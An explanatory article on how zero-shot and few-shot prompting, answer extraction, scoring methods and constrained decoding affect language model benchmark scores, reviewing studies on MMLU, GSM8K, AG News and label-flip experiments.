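# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting in language model benchmarks, and what constrained decoding changes

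## How a benchmark turns a model's text into a score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. A language model is a program that takes in text, the prompt, and extends it one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. An evaluator can give the model each question with instructions alone, which is zero-shot prompting, or put a few solved questions before it, which is few-shot prompting. Each solved question is an example, which many papers call a "demonstration", "exemplar" or "shot". A prompt with k examples is a k-shot prompt.

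Models often score higher when the prompt includes examples. Some of that gain may have little to do with what the model knows, because a scoring program has to find the answer in the model's text before it can mark it, and examples show what an answer should look like. In constrained decoding, also called structured generation, software enforces a required format by blocking every token that would break it at each step. If examples mostly teach format, constrained decoding should make them redundant. Whether it does depends on what goes into a benchmark score.

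This section uses two benchmarks as examples. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K, from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), has about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems.

### From prompt to mark

One MMLU question asks for the bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky and offers Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus as options A to D. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, part of a library of ready-to-run tests from the UK government, puts an instruction before the question that the whole response must consist of "ANSWER:" and a letter. If the model writes "ANSWER: C", the scoring program finds the letter, checks that it matches the answer key, and gives one point. "That's Cassiopeia" would also be correct, but the program would find no letter after "ANSWER:" to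 compare with the key.

The arithmetic question comes from Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*. It asks how much Janet makes each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The prompt asks for step-by-step working and a last line with "ANSWER:" and the result. A good response computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18, and ends with "ANSWER: 18". The answer key comes from a worked solution in the dataset. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) explains that the final number in these solutions always follows "####", so a program can extract it. The program then compares the response's "18" with the key's "18" as strings.

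This comparison is called exact-match scoring. An answer earns a point if the strings are identical and nothing otherwise. Evaluators usually relax this rule slightly. The *Scoring & Metrics* documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, lists options to ignore capital letters, commas or dollar signs. With those options on, "$18" matches the key, but "18.00" still does not.

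lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes the steps that every test in the program follows. A template turns a row of the dataset into a prompt, the model returns a response, filters extract an answer from the response, and a scorer compares that answer with the key and averages the results over all questions. Most format problems arise during answer extraction, the step that the filters perform.

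Language model benchmarks mostly score a model's text by matching strings. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, trace this to what they call the Key Problem. People can word the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for checking whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Human markers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too. So evaluators mostly choose questions that can be answered with a letter or a number, and write code to find that answer in the model's text.

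That code usually relies on regular expressions, which are patterns that match pieces of text. For arithmetic, lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* gives a pattern that captures the number after "The answer is". XTuner, a toolkit for training models, offers a strict method that accepts only a number after "####" and a flexible one that takes the last number in the text. If the correct answer is 18 and the model ends with "Janet makes $18 a day, or $126 a week," the strict method finds nothing and the flexible one returns 126. Both results are extraction failures, and both give a correct answer a score of zero.

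Evaluators can chain several patterns or use a second model to extract the answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) does both for multiple-choice questions. It applies five patterns in a fixed order, then uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whose answer takes precedence if it finds one. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses only a separate model, which is instructed not to solve the question. That model returns the option the response settled on, or one of two failure codes, one for a response with no clear final choice and one for a response with several conflicting choices. A model handles "That's Cassiopeia" far better than a pattern does, but using one brings back some of the Key Problem, because one model's score then depends on another model's reading.

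Extraction can also fail because the output is cut off before the model gives its answer. The sample GSM8K set-up in lm-evaluation-harness's *Your First Task* stops the model at the first blank line, so a response that separates its steps with blank lines would end before it reached a result. For MMLU questions without written reasoning, Inspect Evals allows 16 tokens by default, and an opening such as "Let's consider each option in turn" uses about half of them.

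### The same question in three prompts

Here is Janet's problem, shortened, as a zero-shot prompt:

```
Solve the problem. End with "The answer is" and a number.

Question: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes
with four and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she make a day?
Answer:
```

The first line includes a format request, that is, words that ask for a particular form. Nothing obliges the model to comply. A three-shot prompt can do without the request, because the pattern is there to copy:

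```
Question: Tom has 5 pens and buys 7 more. How many does he have now?
Answer: 5 + 7 = 12. The answer is 12.
```

Question: A train has 6 cars with 20 seats each. How many seats?
Answer: 6 x 20 = 120. The answer is 120.

Question: Ana had $30 and spent $11. How much has she left?
Answer: 30 - 11 = 19. The answer is 19.

Question: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes
with four and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she make a day?
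Answer:
```

These examples show the closing phrase, but they also show that the working should be short, that the answer should be a bare number without a dollar sign, and that the task is arithmetic. A higher score with this prompt would therefore not be enough to tell which of these caused the improvement.

With an enforced format, the prompt can stay exactly as it was in the zero-shot case. The addition sits outside it, in the software that picks the tokens:

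```
Prompt:           the zero-shot prompt above
Required format:  200 to 700 characters of free text,
                  then "The answer is ",
                  then a whole number of at most 10 digits
```

This format follows one that Hugging Face's *Improving Prompt Consistency with Structured Generations* (2024) describes for GSM8K. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, worked on the test with Dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software. The model reasons freely and the software constrains only the ending, an arrangement that later sections call "reason first, then constrain". This guarantees that a number appears in the right place, but not that it is the correct answer, 18. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong must still end with a number.

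How much a model needs any of this depends on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example using an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, adds George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, was trained further to follow requests and answer in conversation, and it gives the name and the dates in office and stops. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, but the natural continuation of a list of solved questions is another solved question. This fits Inspect Evals' recommendation to use its five-shot version of MMLU for base models and its zero-shot version for instruction-tuned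 ones.

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. Chain of thought is older than these models. Lambert recounts that evaluators first drew it out with examples whose solutions included the working, as in the three-shot prompt above, and later by asking the model to think step by step. Reasoning models need neither, but their long outputs make it harder for a scoring program to find the final answer, since a page of working may mention every option and a dozen numbers before it. Lambert reprints the Tülu 3 prompt for MMLU with chain of thought, which states the required closing sentence before the question and again after it, with "REMEMBER" in capitals.

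### Comparing probabilities instead of reading text

Multiple-choice questions allow a way around extraction. Before a model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. An evaluator can skip the writing, look up the probabilities of the listed answers, and take the most probable one as the model's choice. This is log-likelihood scoring. For an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ after a prompt x, Biderman and colleagues give the quantity to compare, here with the tokens numbered from one:

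log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In the constellation question, a model might give the letter C a probability of 0.30 after "Answer:", B 0.10, A 0.05 and D 0.02, and the word "The" 0.40. Log-likelihood scoring would pick C and award the point. If the model instead wrote its most probable token, it would begin with "The", and its score would depend on the rest of the sentence and on the code that extracts the answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* makes the same point with an example in which the most probable next word is "Zygote". The original MMLU code would still give credit if the right letter ranked highest of the four, because it compares only those letters, while HELM, a test suite from Stanford, would give none because it has the model generate text.

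That article investigated why Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on a public leaderboard in 2023 than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face ran three versions of the benchmark on the same models, all with five examples. LLaMA-65B got 63.6% with the original code and 63.7% with HELM, so for this model it made little difference whether the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters or read the letter the model wrote. The third version, an early one from EleutherAI's harness, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, and gave 48.8%. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored higher with this version than with the original code, 33.3% compared with 26.2%. Log-likelihood scoring therefore covers several methods, and their scores for the same model can differ by almost 15 points.

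An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. For example, an answer of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25 and loses to a one-token answer with a probability of 0.3. Many evaluators therefore divide the log-likelihood by the answer's length in tokens or bytes.

The layout of the prompt also matters. Biderman and colleagues tested models zero-shot on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, using two layouts found in the literature. In the first, the prompt contained only the question, and the program compared the probabilities of the answer texts. In the second, the prompt also listed lettered options, and the program compared the probabilities of the letters. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with the first layout to 72.4% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0%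 to 26.6%, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Neither layout required the program to extract an answer from generated text, so format can evidently affect a score even when no answers are lost in extraction.

Log-likelihood scoring suits base models and weak models, which may rank the right answer first long before they can write it in a usable form. The objection is that it gives the model help it would not get in ordinary use, because it rules out every response except the listed ones. It also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide, and it leaves no room for a chain of thought unless the model writes one first. According to Lambert, exact match on generated text has become standard for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. With this method, the score also depends on how well the answer is extracted from the text.

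### Two factors in one score

For generated text, the score breaks down as follows:

**score = P(an answer is extracted) × P(it is correct, given extraction)**

The probability that the program extracts an answer is the extraction rate. Few papers report it alongside accuracy, but *QVAC Genesis III* does, under the name Valid Answer Rate. The rate varies widely with the model and the benchmark. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists failure rates for regular expressions from zero to above 90%. The formula gives no credit when no answer is extracted, but some evaluators do. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, *ABCD* (2026) picks a random option in such cases, so a failed extraction earns about a tenth of a point on average. The extraction rate there was about 98% for most models, so the random picks add about 0.2 points on a scale of 100.

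Neither factor is the same as the share of outputs that contain the correct answer in any form, which is the closer measure of the ability a model showed. Several recent papers report this share separately. *The Format Tax* (2026) calls it lenient accuracy. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) call it task accuracy and contrast it with "output accuracy", which counts a response only if it is both correct and valid JSON, a notation with labelled fields that other programs can read. The share is itself an estimate, because a person or program has to decide which outputs contain the answer, and a lenient grader can miss answers or credit a number that appears by accident.

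Multiplying the share of correct answers by the extraction rate gives the score only if correct and incorrect outputs are equally likely to fit the format, and they often are not. In one test of small models in *The Constraint Tax* (2026), the prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it. The answer was correct in 31.5% of outputs, 70.0% had the required structure, and 24.5% met both conditions. Multiplying the first two figures gives 22%, which is too low. The correct multiplier for 70.0% is the accuracy among well-formed outputs, which was 35% (24.5 ÷ 70.0). Accuracy among the malformed ones was only about 23%, perhaps because harder questions disrupted both the reasoning and the format.

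A hypothetical example shows how much a model's score can differ from its ability. The model answers 1,000 questions twice, first zero-shot and then few-shot. Whenever extraction fails, the program finds no answer.

| Invented figures | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that contain the correct answer | 800 | 790 |
| Correct answers lost in extraction | 150 | 10 |
| Incorrect answers lost in extraction | 100 | 15 |
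| Answers extracted | 750 | 975 |
| Extraction rate | 75% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy among extracted answers | 86.7% | 80% |
| **Score** | **65%** | **78%** |

With examples in the prompt, the score rises by 13 points, but the share of outputs with the correct answer falls from 80% to 79%. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the examples had made the model much better at the task. The accuracy among extracted answers is misleading in the opposite direction. It drops by almost seven points because zero-shot extraction happened to discard half of the incorrect answers and less than a fifth of the correct ones. A better extraction program would have closed nearly the whole score gap without any examples.

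A real 13-point gain could come about in this way, or because the model solves more problems once it has seen some solved. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. The difference matters because evaluators usually aim for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. The most helpful evidence comes from matched comparisons, in which researchers change one thing, such as the examples or the decoder, and hold the rest of the prompt, the expected format and the scoring fixed. These comparisons can help show how far scores move when evaluators add examples, how much of that movement comes from format and how much from better answers, and whether the examples still add anything once software enforces the format.

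## How much scores change when examples are added

Few-shot prompting became a standard way to test language models in 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, ran it on dozens of benchmarks zero-shot, with one example, and with as many examples as the prompt had room for, usually between 10 and 100. The effect was very uneven:

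| GPT-3, accuracy in % | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

LAMBADA consists of passages from novels with the last word missing. A base model given only the passage has no indication that the answer must be a single word, so it may continue with a phrase. Brown and colleagues presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, with each example followed by its missing word. GPT-3's score rose ten points with 15 examples in the prompt but fell almost four with only one, perhaps because one example is too few to establish the pattern. On WebQuestions, examples raised its score by 27 points, and the researchers suspected that the questions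 or the style of their answers were unusual for GPT-3.

Adding examples hardly changed scores on HellaSwag. Brown and colleagues scored it by log-likelihood, so there was no answer format to get wrong. This can't fully explain the small change, because Story Cloze, a similar test scored the same way, still gained 4.5 points.

Size mattered as well. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt lowered the score of the smallest model in the GPT-3 family by almost 20 points.

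These old base-model results are a poor guide to how a chat model will respond to examples. Among base models, larger ones still seem to gain more from them. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports results on 21 benchmarks for base models that learn from text and images together. In the smallest model, three examples made almost no difference to the average score, and one example lowered it slightly. Larger models gained, and the gain tended to grow during training. It was largest for spatial reasoning and absent or negative for reading text in images.

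### Telling a shift from noise

Many of the shifts in later studies are only a few points, which can be less than the sampling error. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of samples fall within roughly two standard errors of the true value. The GSM8K test set has about 1,300 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of about 2.2 points either way. With 200 questions, the margin is 5.5 points. With MMLU's 14,000 it is 0.7, and with the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, it is about 14.

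The margin on a difference between two prompts can be smaller, because both prompts use the same questions. It depends on how many answers change. If examples turn b wrong answers into right ones and c right answers into wrong ones, the score changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. For example, if the examples fix 60 answers out of 1,300 and spoil 34, the score rises by 2.0 points with a margin of 1.5, so the gain is probably real. If they fix 160 and spoil 134, the score also rises by 2.0 points, but the margin is 2.6 and the rise could easily be chance. If a paper gives only the two scores, b and c are unknown, but a reader can treat the two runs as independent. That gives a margin of about 3.1 points here, and it usually overstates the error.

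The choice of examples might also change the score, and adding test questions would not reveal that. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) averaged ten runs with different random seeds so that no single draw of examples decided the result.

Some very large shifts are also hard to interpret because something else changed along with the examples. *LogicDiff* (2026) reports that LLaDA scored 22.0% on GSM8K zero-shot and 70.0% with eight worked examples. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The zero-shot run allowed 256 tokens and the few-shot run allowed 512, so the higher limit may account for an unknown part of the 48-point gain.

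In the same experiment, the benefit of a new decoding method depended on the baseline. The method raised the zero-shot score from 22.0% to 60.7% but did not improve the score when the prompt included eight examples.

### One task, five models, zero to eight examples

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (July 2026), Dwivedi and Soni compared six shot counts on the same test. Five instruction-tuned models, told to answer with only the category name, sorted 200 short news articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The examples came from a fixed pool, ordered by category, and the models ran at temperature zero, so they always chose the most probable token.

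The scores are macro-averaged F1. For each category, precision is the share of articles given that label that actually belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's articles that received the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro average is the unweighted mean of F1 over the four categories. Macro-averaged F1 tends to be close to accuracy when categories are similar in size, as they are here.

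| Macro F1 by number of examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | **0.922** | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | **0.897** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | **0.866** | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | **0.877** | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | **0.907** | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

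Of the two commercial models, Gemini Flash Lite gained at most 0.036 and GPT-4o-mini at most 0.052. Neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.12). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

Scores for Meta's three open-weight Llama models changed far more. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, jumped from 0.525 to 0.865 with a single example. That change is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.59 with no examples and 0.82 to 0.91 with two. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the model could already classify the articles and needed an example to give its answer in the right format. That is plausible, but they give no extraction rate for this model, so the study doesn't show how much of the jump came from formatting.

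With eight examples, the same model's score fell back to 0.553. The paper suggests that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model. I doubt that length alone was the cause, since eight short news items come to several hundred tokens and the model accepts up to 128,000.

Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples. With two examples, the 70B model's score fell from 0.907 to 0.635. It partly recovered with more examples but stayed well below its starting score. Dwivedi and Soni propose that a few examples trigger longer, more deliberative answers and that more examples restore the short format. They do not test a simpler possibility, which is that one, two or three examples cannot cover all four categories and could skew the model towards the ones it has seen. The 70B model's recovery at five examples would fit this, but Scout shows no such recovery.

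The 70B scores in the table are corrected ones. The first parser, the code that reads the label from the output, failed on many of this model's responses, and it failed more often when the prompt contained examples:

| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with no label found, first parser | 19.5% | 40% | 62% | 75% | 76% | 51.5% |
| F1, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
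| F1, corrected parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Adding five examples appeared to lower F1 by 0.54 with the first parser, but by only 0.12 with the corrected one, so more than three-quarters of the apparent drop came from extraction. Examples usually make answers easier to extract, but here they made them harder to extract.

The size of the gap between the two parsers is informative, but Dwivedi and Soni's explanation for it is weak. They say the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, and they quote a response that ends by classifying an article as "World". But the code they print searches for each category name anywhere in the output, so it would have found that label. The quoted response also appears to be longer than the models' 20-token limit. Alternative spellings of "Science/Technology" might account for some failures, but only about a quarter of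 the articles belong to that category.

Some of the remaining few-shot drop could still come from extraction errors. The corrected parser found a label in at least 98% of outputs, but it takes the first category name it finds, which in a wordy response may not be the model's final choice.

The study also uses only one set of examples and one fairly easy task. Small models trained specifically for that task exceed 94% accuracy. The study's large effects are probably real for these prompts, but they are much weaker evidence of how the same models would respond to other examples or tasks.

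*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which also includes AG News, reports quite different results. It compared zero and four examples on five classification tasks, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, was more accurate with four examples in all ten comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. Most of these gains are small enough that they could individually be noise, but their consistency is some evidence of a modest benefit.

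Adding examples changed the scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, by anywhere from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 13.6. Its largest gains were on irony and sarcasm, where its zero-shot scores were low. On AG News, it gained 7.5 points when it answered directly but only 0.9 when it reasoned first. Asking for reasoning had raised its zero-shot score from 78.5% to 84.1%, which left less room for examples to improve it.

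### When examples leave out the reasoning

For tasks that take several steps, it matters a great deal whether the examples include the working. *DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) translated existing benchmarks into 12 Southeast Asian languages and compared zero-shot prompts with three-shot ones on four tasks. Adding three examples notably lowered scores in mathematics and science, but for most models it improved question answering and summarisation.

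The zero-shot prompts for mathematics and science asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the examples gave only final answers. Han and colleagues suspect that the models copied the examples and skipped the reasoning. If so, the drop came from using answer-only examples, and examples with full solutions might not have lowered scores. The study does not compare the two kinds of examples.

Much of the gain on the other two tasks may come from showing the model the expected format. In question answering, the model has to copy its answer from a passage, and the score depends on how many words that answer shares with the reference answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 73.8 zero-shot in English, compared with 87.9 for Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash. Han and colleagues attribute GPT-5.6-Luna's low score to paraphrasing. An example with a copied answer makes the copying requirement clear.

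Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used far more examples. Also in October 2026, they gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 examples on six tasks with 200 test questions each:

| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy in % | Zero-shot | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary Math QA | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
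| Logical Fallacy Detection | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Fact Checker | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| **Average** | **74.5** | **76.9** | **77.8** | **76.9** |

Adding hundreds of examples raised scores by two or three points on average. The average is based on 1,200 questions, and if the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, roughly the size of the best gain. The true margin is probably smaller because both runs used the same questions. However, the best gain came from using 200 examples, one of three settings tested, and picking the best setting after seeing the results tends to overstate its gain.

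Krazius and colleagues ran paired significance tests, but only between the best and second-best set-ups for each task. They did not specifically test zero-shot against few-shot. In one of their tests, on Navigate, 300 examples beat 200 by two points, or four questions. The reported p-value of 0.219 implies that the two set-ups differed in correctness on only six questions, five in favour of 300 examples and one in favour of 200.

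The mathematics result is worth comparing with *DEEPSEA*. In the mathematics test, the zero-shot prompt also restricted the answer to the letter of the correct option, so the examples had no step-by-step reasoning to displace, and the score rose by four to eight points. This fits Han and colleagues' explanation, although even an eight-point gain is uncertain with 200 questions.

Adding more examples did not clearly raise scores. Krazius and colleagues also picked the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300. This averaged 78.3%, slightly higher than any of the fixed sets, with a much shorter prompt.

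Models that already do well on a task often gain little from examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples had minimal effects on the high-scoring models, except for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which lost 6.8%. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight examples selected for each question were mostly no better than none for strong models. On GSM8K, Pushkin and colleagues found that Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 83.8% zero-shot to at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.3% to up to 80.3%.

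### Reasoning models

The best-known advice against few-shot prompting comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model. The report states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format, with no examples. It gives no figures with this advice, so it doesn't show how large the loss was or on which tasks it occurred.

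Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) had reported similar evidence in *From Medprompt to o1*, which tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on medical exams. Some of the same researchers had already raised GPT-4's scores with Medprompt, a method that combined selected examples, chain of thought and voting over several answers. Adding five examples significantly lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Across all the medical benchmarks, the effect of examples was inconsistent and, on average, negative. Voting over several answers still helped on every benchmark.

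Nori and colleagues ran each test three times, and their error bars show how much the score varied between runs. The error bars reflect randomness in the model's output but not sampling error from the choice of questions, which adds a margin of about 1.1 points at o1-preview's zero-shot score of 96.0%.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1, also lost points in *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning in scenarios with deliberately absurd rules. It answered everything correctly zero-shot and between 88% and 98% correctly with examples, depending on the rules. The drop was not limited to reasoning models, and examples hurt several ordinary instruction-tuned models more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect on every set.

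These two tests could show harm from adding examples much more easily than benefit, because zero-shot scores were already at or near the maximum. A model that scores 100% zero-shot cannot improve, and one that scores 96% has little room to, especially as some MedQA questions have faulty answer keys.

By contrast, examples helped R1 a lot on a task where it had room to improve. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose 14.5 points, from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30. The boundary between neighbouring levels is partly a convention of the dataset, so a model can't fully work it out by reasoning about a single review. Labelled examples give some indication of where it lies. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so DeepSeek's advice may hold for that kind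 of task but still be wrong as a general rule.

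## What the examples teach the model

DeepSeek-R1's gain on Amazon reviews probably came from information about the task itself. Examples can also show the answer format, such as a bare number after "The answer is", and the set of allowed answers, such as four news categories. If they include working, they can also show how long the reasoning should be and in what style.

Constrained decoding enforces an output format, so it can replace some of what examples teach a model, but not all of it. How much the examples still help depends on what the model learns from them.

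### Examples with the wrong answers

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wrong answers in the examples do a lot of damage, as they should if examples work like a small training set. The study used six language models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Prompts normally had 16 examples. The researchers replaced each example's answer (its label) with a random one from the allowed set, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative".

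Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even examples with only wrong labels beat having no examples. In three of the four set-ups that tested this, they preserved at least 92% of the gain from correctly labeled examples. The exception was GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter base model, which lost nearly 10 points on classification.

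Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples and scored the models in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the question, and the channel method picks the label that makes the question most probable.

| Change to the examples | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the allowed set | 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels |
| Random labels, plus sentences from an unrelated source as the questions | A further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
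| Random English words as the labels | 5 to 16 points lower than with random allowed labels (direct method), 0 to 2 points lower (channel method) |
| Questions without labels, or labels without questions | Close to having no examples, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the models relied mainly on the allowed labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of a question followed by a label. Whether each question had the correct label mattered much less. On this account, a base model already associates glowing reviews with the word "positive", and the examples only indicate that it should classify reviews. This account also helps explain why scores barely rose with more than eight examples, since a few are enough to show the pattern.

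### Where correct labels matter

A random label is often correct. If a task has two labels, about half of the examples still have the right one. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a direct reply to Min and colleagues, varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of examples with correct labels)

The average slope β₁ was about 0.31, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that became wrong. At that rate, random labels would lower accuracy on a two-label task by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero on some tasks to 0.815 on a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

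Some of the disagreement comes from the set-up. The reply measured accuracy instead of F1 and mainly used the direct method, and it found that the channel method makes scores less sensitive to wrong labels. But the tasks with the lowest slopes were also ones the models could hardly do. Wrong labels can't lower a score much when the model is already guessing, and Min and colleagues note that, with the direct method, several of their models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets. Their averages therefore probably understate how much correct labels matter on tasks a model can do.

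Larger models can follow labels that contradict what they learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in every example but marked the answers against the true ones. A model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels more than three-quarters of the time. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models did not fall below chance. GPT-3 was the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, so their result may partly reflect the models available then.

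Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% accuracy when the examples' labels were swapped, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on what the labels ordinarily mean. But it doesn't always prevent a model from following swapped labels, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and still followed them.

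One experiment replaced the labels in the examples with "foo" and "bar", whose meanings give no hint of the right answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. The largest model must have learned from the examples which kind of sentence pair went with which word.

Recent tests disagree on whether small models can learn changed labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot adopt swapped labels from examples alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters do learn changed labels and improve with more examples. However, the second paper measures improvement, and a model can improve with examples while still getting most of the changed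 labels wrong.

### Format and allowed answers

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the few-shot gain comes from format. They ran four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with no examples and with five, and sorted the outputs into three groups. Some gave an answer outside the allowed set, such as "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. Some gave an allowed answer in a form that the scoring code missed, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment". The rest gave an allowed answer that the code could read. This splits the gain into three parts:

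**gain = allowed-answer part + format part + discrimination part**

Each part is the number of questions that became correct minus the number that stopped being correct, divided by the total number of questions. The allowed-answer part covers outputs that moved into or out of the allowed set, and the format part covers outputs that became readable or unreadable. Discrimination covers questions where both outputs were readable but the model changed its answer.

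The allowed-answer and format parts of the gain were positive for every model and task, and together made up most of it. The discrimination part was small and often negative, because the examples introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Replacing the examples' labels with wrong ones reduced discrimination but hardly affected the other two parts, which helps explain Min and colleagues' result.

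This method probably exaggerates the role of format. If an answer was both unreadable and wrong, and the examples led the model to a readable, correct one, the whole improvement counts as a format gain. The discrimination part also depends on which examples the prompt contains, and it rose considerably when Long and colleagues chose the examples most similar to each question.

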